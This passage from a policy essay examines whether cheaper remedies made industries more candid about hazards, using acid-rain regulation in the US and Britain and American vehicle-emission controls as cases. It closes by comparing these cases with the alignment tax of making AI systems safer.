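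EPRI's doubts were about particular places, such as the Adirondack Mountains of New York, where some lakes were too acidic for sport fish. Nobody could guarantee that cutting emissions in the Midwest would make the rain there less acidic. Sediments showed that a few of the lakes had been acidic for hundreds or thousands of years, and neighbouring lakes could differ widely even when the same rain fell on both. EPRI Journal concluded that acid rain could not be the only cause of the lakes' acidity, and wrote that "so far we can only suspect or assume" that emissions were a source of the problem.

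EPRI demanded much less evidence for cheaper remedies. Richard Balzhiser, who ran its research, wrote that adding lime to the water was "the only certain way of restoring acidified lakes", and cited encouraging results from Sweden. He also preferred developing cleaner kinds of power station to fitting scrubbers to "middle-aged boilers". This resembles solution aversion, but a more innocent explanation is that trying a cheap remedy on weak evidence makes sense, because little is lost if it fails.

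Balzhiser mainly proposed more research. EPRI wanted a five-year, $890 million national programme that could answer the main questions by 1988. More than half the money would go to developing and testing ways to control emissions. EPRI's scientists may have been sincere, but their employers, the utilities, would gain from the wait even if the research confirmed the danger. When Congress later debated a law, Kulp estimated that it would cost $4 billion to $7 billion a year, so one year's delay would have saved several times the cost of the programme.

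The industry's political campaign concentrated on cost, which could worry households whatever they believed about acid rain's effect on lakes. Coal and electricity companies, including Peabody, Southern Company and Ohio Edison, funded Citizens for Sensible Control of Acid Rain, which operated from 1983 to 1991. SourceWatch's *Citizens for Sensible Control of Acid Rain* reports that in 1986 the group wrote to more than 600,000 people, claiming that an acid rain bill would cost industry and utilities about $110 billion and raise electricity rates by 30 per cent.

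All of this is weaker evidence of private belief than DuPont's internal assessment of June 1986. EPRI's magazine was public, though written partly for utilities, and it conceded more than the advertisement had. EPRI's scientists seem to have accepted that power stations contributed to acid rain, but doubted how much damage this did and whether scrubbers would repair it. If so, the advertisement exaggerated the uncertainty about the cause, although there was real uncertainty about the damage.

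### Who stood to lose

*An Acid Reign*, a March 1984 opinion article in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, described the Edison Electric Institute and the National Coal Association as officially united against new legislation but privately divided over which plan to accept if they had to. High-sulphur coal producers warned that a switch to cleaner coal would eliminate more than 40,000 mining jobs. In private they hinted that, if a law was unavoidable, they would prefer one that required scrubbers. Low-sulphur producers set up their own lobby, the Alliance for Clean Energy, to promote their coal as the remedy.

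Both groups of producers could read the same research on lakes and fish, but their coal differed in sulphur content, and each favoured the remedy that would keep its own mines busy. This is good evidence that cost affected lobbying positions. It is weaker evidence about stated belief, because a company can advertise low-sulphur coal without taking a view on what killed the fish, just as Johnson Wax could advertise its sprays.

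Joskow and Schmalensee found a similar division among the states. During the 1980s, states that mined high-sulphur coal generally opposed any new controls. Members of Congress from the West and the Northeast proposed many acid rain bills, but their states did not want to bear the cost. Those states opposed a national electricity tax that would have helped the Midwest to pay, as well as any further requirement for scrubbers.

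The permits Congress eventually gave out show how differently the law treated clean and dirty power stations. The table uses Joskow and Schmalensee's figures, in thousands of tons of sulphur dioxide a year.

| Generating units | Emissions in the mid-1980s | Permits per year, 2000–2009 | Permits as a share of emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large and very dirty | 9,451 | 2,412 | 26% |
| Other dirty units | 3,553 | 2,333 | 66% |
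| Moderately clean | 2,793 | 3,186 | 114% |
| Clean | 363 | 864 | 238% |

If its output stayed the same, a utility with only clean units would have more than twice the permits it needed and could sell the rest, making its mitigation cost negative. The owner of a large, dirty unit would have to cut emissions by three-quarters or buy permits. These figures show who stood to gain, but Joskow and Schmalensee did not record what each utility said about the bill or the science, so the figures cannot show whether the clean utilities were also more candid.

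New political leaders probably did more to end the deadlock than any change in the industry. Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state, had blocked acid rain bills as Senate majority leader. In late 1988 George Mitchell of Maine, a state that suffered from acid rain, won the vote to replace him, and George H. W. Bush won the presidency after promising to halve the pollution that caused it. But Chan, Stavins and colleagues (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System and the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990*, think that neither the Bush administration nor Congress would have accepted such a large cut without the savings that trading promised.

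The administration also gave the permits away, because selling them would have roughly doubled the cost of the law. Chan and colleagues regard this as critical to winning "the support, or at least the acquiescence" of the Midwestern utilities that expected to lose. The free permits gave these utilities a financial reason to change their lobbying position, but did not require them to say anything new about acid rain.

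### Cheaper than anyone had forecast

Cost forecasts made before the law took effect were mostly far too high. The table lists them with later estimates. The figures cover different things, so only large differences between them are meaningful. For example, Citizens for Sensible Control of Acid Rain was discussing an earlier bill and gave a single total instead of an annual cost.

| Date | Who made the estimate | Cost | Reported by |
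|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Citizens for Sensible Control of Acid Rain | $110 billion | SourceWatch |
| About 1990 | Edison Electric Institute | Up to $4.5 billion a year | Cochran |
| 1990 | EPA | $6.1 billion | Chan and colleagues |
| 1998 | EPRI | $1.7 billion | Chan and colleagues |
| 1998 | Resources for the Future, a think tank | $1.1 billion | Chan and colleagues |
| 2012 | Schmalensee and Stavins, from several studies | $0.5–2 billion a year | Schmalensee and Stavins |

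The trade association's forecast comes from Cochran's *Debunking Clean Air Scare Tactics*, a blog post for the Environmental Defense Fund, which had promoted the permit scheme. Cochran presents the forecast as one of the industry's scare stories, but it was lower than the EPA's. Other industry predictions fit that description better. The utility American Electric Power warned of "the potential destruction of the Midwest economy", and power companies expected to pay $1,000 to $1,500 per ton removed, but the actual cost was $100 to $200 for most of the programme.

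Western coal explains much of the gap. In the first phase, 52 per cent of the regulated units complied mainly by switching to low-sulphur coal or blending it with other coal, which produced 59 per cent of the reduction. Only about 10 per cent installed scrubbers. Many engineers had believed that old boilers could take only a little western coal without expensive alterations, but some power stations managed blends of up to 40 per cent. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of the early reduction to the railway reforms, which were unrelated to acid rain.

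So the remedy had been getting cheaper throughout the 1980s, while the industry campaigned against a law. But people can respond only to a cost they know about, and in 1990 even the EPA still expected a high one, so the campaign is weaker evidence than it first appears against the idea that a falling cost makes an industry more candid. Utilities found out about the lower cost in 1993, when permits at the EPA's first auction sold for less than the industry had predicted. Several companies cancelled their orders for scrubbers.

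If cheaper safeguards change what an industry says about a hazard, utilities should have become more willing to blame power stations for acid rain after 1993. There is no clear evidence that they did. Chan and colleagues, and Schmalensee and Stavins, discuss the programme's costs, emissions and politics at length but describe no such change, though neither group set out to look for one. The industry did change its account of the cost, since EPRI's estimate in 1998 was less than a third of the EPA's original forecast. One participant at a 2011 workshop on the programme had opposed the requirement to monitor emissions continuously but later thought it central to the programme's legitimacy.

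Utilities could have accepted the science after 1993 without saying so. Congress had already passed the law, so they had little reason to attack the evidence or endorse it. In the earlier rule, B > pC, both the benefit of speaking and the risk were now small. The acid rain programme is therefore a poor test of whether a cheap remedy leads an industry to acknowledge a risk, because utilities learned that the remedy was cheap only after the argument was over.

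There is a little more evidence about lobbying. In 2005 the EPA issued a rule that would have cut sulphur emissions to 70 per cent below their 2003 level, and the following year some utilities joined several states in suing the agency over it. Cheap compliance in the past had not made these utilities welcome every tighter limit. But permits were no longer cheap, as the price had passed $1,200 a ton in 2005, partly because utilities expected the new rule.

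In 1991 the Edison Electric Institute helped to back the Information Council on the Environment, an advertising campaign that cast doubt on global warming. The first permit auction was still two years away, so the institute had not yet learned that its fears about the acid rain law were exaggerated. Utilities also had no cheap way to cut carbon dioxide, as western coal had given them for sulfur dioxide. The campaign fits the idea that industries dispute hazards whose remedies look expensive, but it could equally reflect a habit the institute had formed in the 1980s.

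### Doubts that proved sound

Some of the industry's scepticism turned out to be justified. Congress set up the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program in 1980, and it spent about $600 million over ten years. Its researchers exposed crops to simulated acid rain and found no significant effect on growth, even when it was ten times as acidic as the rain then falling on the eastern states. Forest surveys found no regional decline without a natural explanation, with the possible exception of red spruce high in the north-eastern mountains. Those trees made up less than 0.01 per cent of the forest east of the Mississippi.

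The damage to lakes was real but limited. In the Adirondacks, the worst-affected region, about 10 per cent of the lake area had a pH below 6, and researchers generally thought acid rain was the most common cause. Kulp cited an estimate that restoring all the lakes there that had lost their fish to acid would be worth $1 million to $13 million to anglers. He recommended a slower policy, under which utilities would replace or clean up each power station when it was about 40 years old. Kulp had run the government's research, so one cannot dismiss his doubts as the utilities' self-interest.

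According to Joskow and Schmalensee, the programme's findings had no visible effect on the debate in 1990. The two explanations they report are that the researchers had concentrated on good science and neglected questions that mattered for policy, and that environmental groups did not support the programme.

Yet the law's benefits far exceeded its costs, for a reason that hardly figured in the debate. Sulphur dioxide also forms fine particles that damage people's lungs and hearts, and evidence of this grew rapidly during the 1990s. Schmalensee and Stavins put the programme's benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year, with more than 95 per cent coming from better health. The benefits to lakes and forests were probably worth less than the programme cost, partly because ecosystems recover more slowly than scientists had expected.

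Sceptics of acid rain had also missed this danger. In 1983 EPRI Journal called the link to human health "more tenuous" and less urgent than the effects on ecosystems. Kulp wrote in 1990 that the available data suggested the effect on lungs was "not very significant". So the industry was partly right about trees but badly wrong about the total harm, which its opponents did not know either.

This makes it harder to judge the industry's candour, because agreement with critics is a fair measure of honesty only when the critics are right. A utility that denied in 1985 that acid rain was seriously damaging forests was closer to the later evidence than an environmental group that blamed acid rain for dying trees. If the utility had changed its statement after western coal became cheap, the new statement might have been less accurate than the old one.

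### Britain's expensive scrubbers

In Britain the authorities adopted the remedy although it had not become cheap. The Central Electricity Generating Board, a state-owned company, supplied most of the electricity in England and Wales and produced about 55 per cent of Britain's sulphur dioxide in 1980. Some of this blew across the North Sea and fell on Scandinavia, where lakes were losing their fish. By 1984 the European Community was considering a directive that would cut sulphur emissions from large plants by 60 per cent by 1995, and twelve countries had formed a "30% club" that promised a smaller cut.

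That May Robin Nicholson, the government's chief scientific adviser, organised a private briefing for Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister. In his covering note, *Presentation on Acid Deposition*, Nicholson (1984) predicted that the briefing would leave the impression that the acidification of lakes was "fairly well understood" and that the long-term solution was to reduce emissions from power stations and vehicles. Scrubbers were "effective but expensive", and technologies under development would be more cost-effective. The decline of forests, by contrast, was "poorly understood", and Nicholson saw a real danger that people would demand costly measures that did not work.

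The generating board was well represented at the briefing. Peter Chester, who ran its research laboratories, was to present the remedies, and Nicholson warned Thatcher that its chairman, Walter Marshall, might use the briefing to press the board's view. The slides, some of them apparently the board's, include a chart of barley yields headed "A little bit of sulphur does you good!" According to another, Swedish scientists blamed acid in 1972 for slower forest growth, and later analysis did not confirm it. The board was also paying for research by the Royal Society and the Scandinavian academies into why lakes had lost their fish.

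Its spending plans suggest that it took the prospect of controls seriously. The slides describe a three-year programme, costing about £50 million, to develop cleaner ways of burning coal and to "prepare for" scrubbers "if necessary". As with DuPont's research on substitutes, though, the spending could reflect a belief about the hazard or about future rules.

A scrubber for a large 2,000-megawatt power station would cost £135 million to £160 million to build and would use 50 to 75 megawatts of the station's output. Meeting the 60 per cent target by 1995 would require investing £1.4 billion and then spending £350 million a year. The slides suggest, with a question mark, that importing low-sulphur coal might save money, but imports of five million tonnes were expected to cut national emissions by only 2 per cent.

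Ministers were more guarded in public, though they did not contradict the briefing. Hansard (1984), the official record of Parliament, shows that in March 1984 a member described dying trees in the Black Forest and asked for urgent action. The minister replied that the damage had many different aspects and that even the Swedes now distinguished the problems of forests from those of lakes. Nicholson drew the same distinction in the note to Thatcher two months later, but also told her that scientists understood the lakes fairly well and that cutting emissions was the solution. The minister used the distinction to answer a call for action and left out both of those points.

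In April 1986 the environment minister, William Waldegrave, told Parliament that to be certain of meeting the 30 per cent target, Britain would need scrubbers at two major power stations, at a capital cost of about £300 million (Hansard, 1986). On 11 September the government announced that it would authorise scrubbers at three existing stations and require new ones to use cleaner technology. The environment secretary, Nicholas Ridley, confirmed this in Parliament (Hansard, 1986). The three existing stations had a total capacity of 6,000 megawatts (Hansard, 1987).

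Waldegrave's figure works out at £150 million for each station, in the middle of the range on the slides two years earlier. Scrubbers had not become noticeably cheaper, at least before allowing for inflation, so a fall in their price cannot explain the decision. Damage to Norway's lakes and soils was a prominent consideration for the government, which was also under pressure from its neighbours and the draft directive. In a later answer, a minister gave the further reason that rising demand for electricity was beginning to push emissions up again (Hansard, 1987).

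The government did not speak much more strongly about the hazard after it accepted the cost of scrubbers. Waldegrave, who attended the 1984 briefing according to Nicholson, said in October 1986 that the scrubbers should reduce the sulphur falling on Scandinavia by about 1 to 2 per cent by 1997. He also said he knew of no evidence that the board's current emissions had damaged plants (Hansard (1986)). If the cost had kept ministers cautious, one might expect them to have spoken more freely once they had agreed to pay it. They may have thought the damage was modest, a view that later research on forests partly supports.

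The British case shows that an industry can adopt a remedy while it is still expensive, but Waldegrave told Parliament that electricity consumers would bear the cost. The board had no real competitors, so it could recover most of its spending through higher prices, and its own mitigation cost was much lower than the figure of £150 million a station suggests. American utilities could be less sure of recovering their spending. Illinois Power, for example, abandoned its plan for scrubbers because state regulators would not promise in advance to let it charge customers for them.

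In *The Interest-Based Explanation of International Environmental Policy* (1994), Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta compared governments' positions more systematically, sorting countries by how badly pollution affected them and how much it would cost to reduce it. They predicted that a country with severe damage and low costs would push for a strict treaty, and that one with little damage and high costs would resist. They found that these predictions broadly fitted countries' positions on both the Montreal Protocol and the 1985 Helsinki Protocol, which required a 30 per cent cut in sulphur emissions.

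Britain, which exported much of its sulphur and faced a large bill for scrubbers, did not sign the Helsinki Protocol. This fits Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's theory and suggests that costs influence governments as well as firms. But the theory concerns support for treaties, and a government can oppose a treaty while accepting the science behind it, as Nicholson's note shows. The theory also does not easily explain why Britain changed course in 1986, when scrubbers cost about as much as before. Later research found that acid rain was doing more harm in Scotland, Wales and Cumbria than officials had thought, but the government had already approved the scrubbers.

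## Vehicle emissions: smog, catalysts and leaded petrol

Engineers at American carmakers accepted in 1954 that exhaust was a major cause of smog, about five years before the industry had a cheap device to offer. The companies continued to dispute parts of the science in public.

### What caused Los Angeles smog

Smog became severe in Los Angeles in 1943, when people downtown at first took the haze for a Japanese gas attack. Around 1950 Arie Haagen-Smit, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, worked out how smog forms. Sunlight makes hydrocarbons from unburned fuel react with nitrogen oxides to produce ozone and a brown haze. Cars emitted both hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides. The Stanford Research Institute, which was studying smog for the oil industry, attacked the theory.

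In February 1953 Kenneth Hahn, an elected supervisor of Los Angeles County, asked Henry Ford II whether his company was working on ways to reduce exhaust. Ford's news department answered that exhaust gases "are dissipated in the atmosphere quickly and do not present an air-pollution problem", so the company had done no research on eliminating them (reprinted in Hahn 1967, *Air Pollution—1967*). General Motors replied that Los Angeles was the only place complaining, which suggested some other cause.

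Ate Up With Motor's *Before the Muskie Act*, a timeline of early emission rules, describes how a trip to Los Angeles changed the engineers' minds. A committee from the Automobile Manufacturers Association visited the city in January 1954. Most of its members had never seen severe smog, and two Chrysler engineers later wrote that the trip quickly made them "believers". A year after the visit, the Stanford institute conceded that Haagen-Smit was essentially right. It called car exhaust the largest source of hydrocarbons in the city's air and proposed devices that would cut those emissions by at least 60 per cent.

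The companies' public position changed more slowly. Pop History Dig, a history website critical of the industry, reports that carmakers conceded in 1954 that exhaust could form ozone. In 1955 they said nobody had proved that this caused sore eyes or damaged crops. When better proof arrived in 1957, they went back to arguing that the problem was unique to Los Angeles. As late as 1960, an official of the trade association told Congress that the city's smog might well come from cars, but blamed its severity on the mountains, light winds and strong sunlight. This was partly true, and Hahn had written in his letter that geography made the smog worse. But by then other cities, including New York and Philadelphia, were reporting similar smog.

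No cheap remedy existed while the engineers were changing their minds. The industry hoped to release a device in 1958 that cut off fuel when a car slowed down, but county officials found that it reduced hydrocarbons by less than 25 per cent and was not worth the money. In *Two Cheers for Air Pollution Control*, Chowkwanyun leaves open whether the companies lacked commitment or faced a real engineering problem.

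In 1959 James Chandler, a Ford engineer, said that smog "is not bad enough to warrant the enormous cost" of fitting three million cars with afterburners, which burn off leftover fuel in the exhaust. He did not deny the harm or call the remedy impossible. Someone with that view could support a cheaper device without changing their mind about smog.

### A ten-dollar device

The first cheap remedy dealt with gases that leak past an engine's pistons into the crankcase, the compartment below. Cars had vented these gases to the air. A valve and a tube, which cost the customer about $10, could send them back into the engine to burn. Engineers had known the principle since the 1920s, and some taxis and military vehicles already used it.

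In July 1959 General Motors researchers told the trade association that crankcase gases made up a much larger share of a car's hydrocarbon emissions than people had assumed. General Motors put the share at 40 per cent, while some outside researchers thought it was 10 to 15 per cent. In November the industry promised to fit a device to control these gases to new cars sold in California.

Here the industry raised its estimate of part of the hazard just as it was preparing to offer a cheap remedy for that part. The estimate may have been honest, but it also made a $10 device look like a large contribution and made exhaust, which was much more expensive to clean, look less important. The research director of American Motors wrote in a memo that the announcement was timed to "possibly slow down any regulatory action" and discourage the governor from calling a special session of the legislature.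 The industry apparently hoped that a small remedy would weaken support for a bigger one, an effect Hagmann and colleagues later found with green-energy defaults.

The governor called the session anyway in 1960, and the legislature passed a law that would require exhaust controls on new cars starting one year after the state approved two suitable devices.

### The agreement and the outside suppliers

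The carmakers agreed in 1953 to research pollution jointly, and in 1955 they signed a licence that let them share the resulting technology without paying royalties. Sharing can spread a good device quickly, but it also meant that no company could gain much by inventing one first, or use it to raise its rivals' costs. In January 1958 the trade association's engineering committee said it wanted a single announcement and adoption date for any device, so that no company would gain "competitive publicity advantages". Ford had recently annoyed the others by publicising its work on catalysts.

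Chrysler tested the agreement next. In 1962 its engineers found that they could meet California's exhaust standard with inexpensive engine adjustments, mainly a leaner fuel-air mixture and different spark timing. The company announced that it would try this "Cleaner Air Package" on cars in California, and other members of the association criticised it privately. In February 1964 a Ford engineer recorded that a Chrysler representative was sorry about how far things had gone and wanted to cooperate again.

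By then the committee had decided to delay compliance until the 1967 models. In March 1964 its secretary suggested that if California approved catalytic devices from other firms, the carmakers could say they lacked the engineering time to fit them to 1966 models. In June the state approved four devices from outside suppliers: three catalytic converters and an afterburner. In August the four main carmakers announced they would meet the standard in 1966 after all, using their own systems.

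Between March and August, carmakers began to face the prospect of having to buy equipment from outsiders. Nobody had discovered a cheaper remedy in that time, and Chrysler had known about its engine adjustments for two years. Dexter (1979), in *Case Study of the Innovation Process*, a report on catalytic converters for the US Department of Transportation, adds that only Chrysler's system was cheaper than the outside devices. The other carmakers' systems cost about the same as those devices, so price alone does not explain why no carmaker used the suppliers' equipment on new cars.

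The cheap remedy also worked badly. When California tested 532 cars from the 1966 model year, more than half exceeded at least one limit. Emissions of nitrogen oxides, which the state did not yet regulate, had gone up.

In 1965 Hahn told President Lyndon Johnson that twelve years of asking for voluntary action had failed and that Congress should pass a law. Los Angeles County also asked the federal government to investigate whether the companies had conspired. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the carmakers and their association, alleging that they had agreed to delay pollution controls. Lloyd Cutler, the association's lawyer, replied that no one had previously sued an industry for sharing technology to solve a public health problem.

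The two sides settled that September. The companies had to end the licence agreement but admitted nothing, and a judge sealed the grand jury's evidence. A confidential Justice Department memo had recommended criminal charges. In May 1971 Phillip Burton, a congressman from California, published it in the Congressional Record (1971).

Prosecutors chose the documents to support their argument, and no court tested them because the case never went to trial. The documents are good evidence that carmakers planned what to say about timing, but they contain much less about what anyone believed about health. A DuPont manager who dealt with the carmakers wrote in 1959 that they were working on exhaust devices "solely to protect themselves" against bad publicity and future laws, though this was an outsider's impression.

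### The law of 1970

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut the three main pollutants from cars by about 90 per cent: carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by 1976. Congress deliberately set limits that existing technology could not meet, and based them on health instead of cost. The table gives the limits in grams per mile, taken from *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Chen, Abeles and colleagues, 2004).

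| | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with no controls | 8.7 | 90 | 3.4 |
| Federal limit, 1970 | 4.1 | 34 | None |
| Original limits for 1975–76 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Limits actually applied in 1975 | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Limits actually applied in 1981 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

By then the carmakers no longer disputed the basic chemistry. In a 1970 advertisement, General Motors explained that hydrocarbons react with other gases in sunlight to form smog, and said it had "accepted this challenge" of cleaning the air. A company can accept that exhaust causes smog and still think the remaining harm is small. Ernest Starkman, a General Motors vice-president, told the Senate in 1972 that the new limits "do not appear to be warranted" to protect health or plants, even in the most polluted communities.

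Chrysler argued in a full-page New York Times advertisement in 1973 that people had exaggerated the danger of exhaust to health, and that no carmaker it knew of could meet both the 1975 and 1976 limits. It also said the controls could add $1,300 to the cost of buying and running a car for five years. The oil company Mobil ran an advertisement the same year calling the policy a "$66 billion mistake". Chen and colleagues found that the industry generally relied more on arguments about cost than on claims that the limits were unnecessary or impossible to meet.

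The claim that the limits were impossible was the easiest to test. At government hearings in 1972, carmakers said that the technology was not ready for mass production. Engelhard, a catalyst maker, replied that it had run a converter for 25,000 miles within the 1975 limits, and later reported a run of 50,000 miles. Ford objected that Engelhard had used lead-free petrol and a special oil, neither of which would be on general sale in 1975, and that the longer test had not followed the official driving cycle. The objections were reasonable, but Ford had also signed a contract for Engelhard to supply up to 60 per cent of its converters.

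Chrysler stopped using Engelhard as a supplier. Engelhard's officials said this was punishment for contradicting Chrysler in public, while Chrysler said the reasons were economic. Chrysler was a smaller company than General Motors or Ford and had less money to invest, but it was spending only 10 to 16 per cent as much as either of them on emission research, so its failure to find a solution is weak evidence that none existed.

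### Honda's engine and General Motors' change of position

In December 1972 the EPA certified that a Honda engine met the original 1975 limits without a catalytic converter. In this engine, called the CVCC, the spark lit a small pocket of fuel-rich mixture, which then ignited a much leaner mixture in the rest of the cylinder. The fuel burned more slowly and completely, which left less carbon monoxide and fewer hydrocarbons.

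Honda had shown that a small four-cylinder car could meet the limits, but not that a heavy American car could. Honda's engine also could not meet the strictest nitrogen oxide limit without additions that might have ruined its performance. Ford and Chrysler had both bought licences to make the engine, which weakened their case when they asked Congress to freeze the limits at their 1974 level.

A court had meanwhile ordered the EPA to reconsider the carmakers' request for more time. In April 1973 the agency postponed the 1975 limits by a year and set interim limits that were looser but still tight enough to encourage converters. General Motors, which had joined the lawsuit for a delay, then told Congress that converters would be ready for its 1975 cars. It said they would save enough fuel to cover their $150 price. Ford and Chrysler still wanted the freeze, and Chrysler argued that converters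 would raise costs, save no fuel and do nothing to reduce pollution.

All three companies had access to the same health research, so it cannot explain why they disagreed, but their costs differed. General Motors had invested heavily in converters, perhaps $215 million by one estimate, and its 1974 cars had the worst fuel economy of any American carmaker's. Engineers had been reducing emissions through engine adjustments that wasted fuel. With a converter to clean the exhaust, they could tune the engine for efficiency again. General Motors reportedly planned to put converters on some 1975 cars even if Congress froze the limits.

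General Motors therefore stopped claiming that the remedy was not ready once it had one that suited its business, though the looser interim limits also made the target easier to meet. There is no clear evidence that it withdrew Starkman's claim about health at the same time. Chrysler, which had no remedy it liked, kept making both arguments. It did say that with another year's work, its cars could meet looser limits proposed by California without using catalysts.

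By June 1973 the EPA's acting head had concluded that the original limits for carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons were technologically feasible. Senator Muskie, who had led work on the law, pointed out in his speech *The 1970 Clean Air Act* (1973) that carmakers had called those two limits impossible and were now saying the same about the nitrogen oxide limit.

### How a converter works and what it cost

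A catalyst speeds up a chemical reaction without being used up. In the converters of 1975, hot exhaust flowed over pellets or a ceramic honeycomb with a thin coating of platinum or a similar metal. On the metal's surface, carbon monoxide combined with oxygen to form carbon dioxide:

2CO + O₂ → 2CO₂

Hydrocarbons also react with oxygen, producing carbon dioxide and water. Lead ruins the process by building up on the metal and blocking the gases from reaching it. The oil industry added lead to petrol to prevent engine knock, so cars with converters needed unleaded petrol.

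Nitrogen oxides are harder to remove, because the catalyst has to take oxygen away from them:

2NO + 2CO → N₂ + 2CO₂

Too much oxygen in the exhaust hinders this reaction, while too little leaves carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons unburned. A three-way converter, which treats all three pollutants, works well only when the engine burns about 14.5 parts of air to one part of fuel. A sensor measures the oxygen in the exhaust, and a small computer uses the reading to keep correcting the mixture.

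The first converters added about $110 to the price of a new car in 1975. This was less than General Motors had forecast and far less than Chrysler's forecast of $1,300. But Chrysler had included five years of fuel and maintenance and had assumed the stricter 1976 limits. Congress and the EPA postponed those limits, so nobody found out what meeting them on time would have cost.

Emission control costs rose as the limits tightened, then fell slightly between 1981 and 1994 while the limits stayed the same. Chen and colleagues estimate that all the emission equipment on a 1981 car cost $875 to $1,350 at 2002 prices. The 1975 converter alone cost $110, or about $370 at 2002 prices. Chen and colleagues also found that carmakers' forecasts tended to overestimate costs and regulators' forecasts to underestimate them, with larger errors by the carmakers.

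### Why General Motors gave up leaded petrol

General Motors had more reason than most companies to defend lead, because until 1962 it part-owned the Ethyl Corporation, which made the lead additive. For decades most public health experts accepted that the body could tolerate small amounts of lead, a view promoted by Robert Kehoe, a scientist whose work Ethyl funded. The geochemist Clair Patterson began to challenge that consensus in the mid-1960s.

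Carmakers knew by 1957 that lead damaged catalysts. That year an industry research group that included General Motors called lead compounds "notorious catalyst poisons", but it thought inventing a catalyst that could withstand lead was more practical than removing lead from petrol. After General Motors chose catalytic converters for its 1975 cars, it needed unleaded fuel and came to favour it.

General Motors seems to have wanted unleaded petrol to protect the catalytic converter. Chowkwanyun writes that manufacturers were phasing out lead because it damaged the new converters, and there is no clear sign that General Motors cited the danger to people. The official health case was also still taking shape. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* reports that when the EPA proposed a limit on health grounds in February 1972, the official who wrote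 it struggled to find scientists who would support it publicly. General Motors could ask for unleaded petrol without taking a position on the health question, which many experts regarded as unsettled.

The company also had little to gain from raising the health issue. It already had a sufficient engineering reason for removing lead, and admitting that lead harmed people would have prompted questions about its years as an owner of Ethyl. That motive is a guess, but the reversal shows that a company can support removing a hazardous substance without acknowledging the hazard.

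### The same argument over nitrogen oxides

If success with one pollutant makes an industry more open about the next, carmakers should have accepted limits on nitrogen oxides more readily once converters proved affordable. General Motors told senators in 1967 that it was not convinced these gases were a serious health problem. In early 1975, with its own converters already on sale, its vice-president for environmental affairs called the three-way version, which also reduces nitrogen oxides, "a theoretical possibility".

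Volvo and Saab had a commercial reason to prove that carmakers could meet the nitrogen oxide limit that American companies were calling impossible. Rising wages and a strong currency were making Swedish cars expensive in America, and both companies hoped that better technology would protect their sales. In June 1976 California announced the results for a Volvo with a three-way converter. The car emitted 0.17 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, less than half that limit, and also met the original limits for the other two pollutants. It used less fuel than Volvo's more polluting 1976 models.

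Many in the American industry were furious, and Ford's head of car engineering dismissed California's statement as "half a press release". Some of the technical objections were fair. Volvo had tested only a four-cylinder engine, the sensor needed replacing every 15,000 miles, and the system relied on fuel injection, which cost $150 more than a carburettor. Critics also worried about the supply of rhodium, the rare metal that breaks down nitrogen oxides.

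Carmakers had been asking for relief throughout this period. In 1975 Chrysler wanted a nitrogen oxide limit of 3.1 grams per mile, nearly eight times the original target. That summer a House subcommittee rejected attempts to give the industry still more time, according to a news report filed with the White House memo *Auto Emissions* (Duval, 1975). A filibuster killed a set of amendments in 1976, as Muskie (1977) recalled in *Auto Emissions Fact Sheet*, and Congress passed a new version in 1977. The new law postponed the original hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit to 1981, and loosened the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile.

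By early 1978 General Motors had decided to put three-way converters on all its American cars from the 1981 model year. The company had again stopped doubting a device once it had a version it could sell. Its good experience with the first converters had not made it less sceptical of three-way converters, perhaps because the first ones cheaply controlled only carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons. Controlling nitrogen oxides required a new metal, a sensor and electronic controls, and in 1975 nobody knew what these would cost in mass production.

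Carmakers continued to oppose tighter rules. Pop History Dig reports that the industry fought California's programme to promote electric cars and north-eastern states' attempts to adopt California's limits. The federal limit for nitrogen oxides did not reach 0.4 until the 1994 model year. But in 1999 Ford announced that its full-size pickup trucks would meet the limits for cars, which were then much stricter than those for trucks.

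### Carbon dioxide

Catalytic converters could not help with climate change, since they turn carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons into carbon dioxide. Carmakers had no comparable device for carbon dioxide, so to reduce emissions of it they had to make cars that burned less fuel or ran on something else, which affected the size and power of the vehicles they sold.

The news service E&E News reported in 2020 that researchers at Ford and General Motors had found evidence in the 1960s and 1970s that burning fossil fuels was warming the planet. They included Gilbert Plass at Ford and Ruth Reck at General Motors, who both published on the subject. Published research is weaker evidence of what executives believed than the briefing that circulated among Exxon's managers in 1982, but both companies employed people who could have explained the risk to their executives.

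Both companies nevertheless belonged to the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that campaigned against the Kyoto climate treaty. Ford left in 1999 and General Motors in 2000, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Clean Cars Now*. By then their scientists had been studying climate change for decades, and neither company had a fix comparable to a $110 device.

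## What it costs to make AI systems safer

AI developers are in much the same position as carmakers in 1975, who had an affordable device to cut some pollutants but nothing comparable for carbon dioxide. A developer can now block most attempts to get its models' help with chemical weapons for about 1 per cent more computing. Nobody knows what it would cost to ensure that a system far more capable than today's does what its developer intends, or whether any existing method would be enough.

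### Three kinds of tax

Jan Leike divides the alignment tax into three parts. The performance tax is the ability a model loses when its developer aligns it. The development tax is the effort and money spent on aligning it, including researchers' time, computing and payments to people who rate the model's answers. The time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to make a trained model safe enough to release.

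In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike suggests converting lost performance into computing. If the safer model matches the other one only by writing two answers to every question and keeping the better one, it uses twice as much computing, and the tax is 100 per cent. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, it uses 1.3 times as much computing, a tax of 30 per cent. (Leike's post says 40 per cent, which counts all four answers as extra.)

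Other burdens need their own units. One can measure wrongly refused requests as a share of all harmless ones, delay in months, and staff time in hours or wages. Leike guesses that developing InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions, cost roughly 5 to 20 per cent as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was built on. Making GPT-3 follow instructions took about nine months, and repeating the process later took about three because the team could reuse its data and code.

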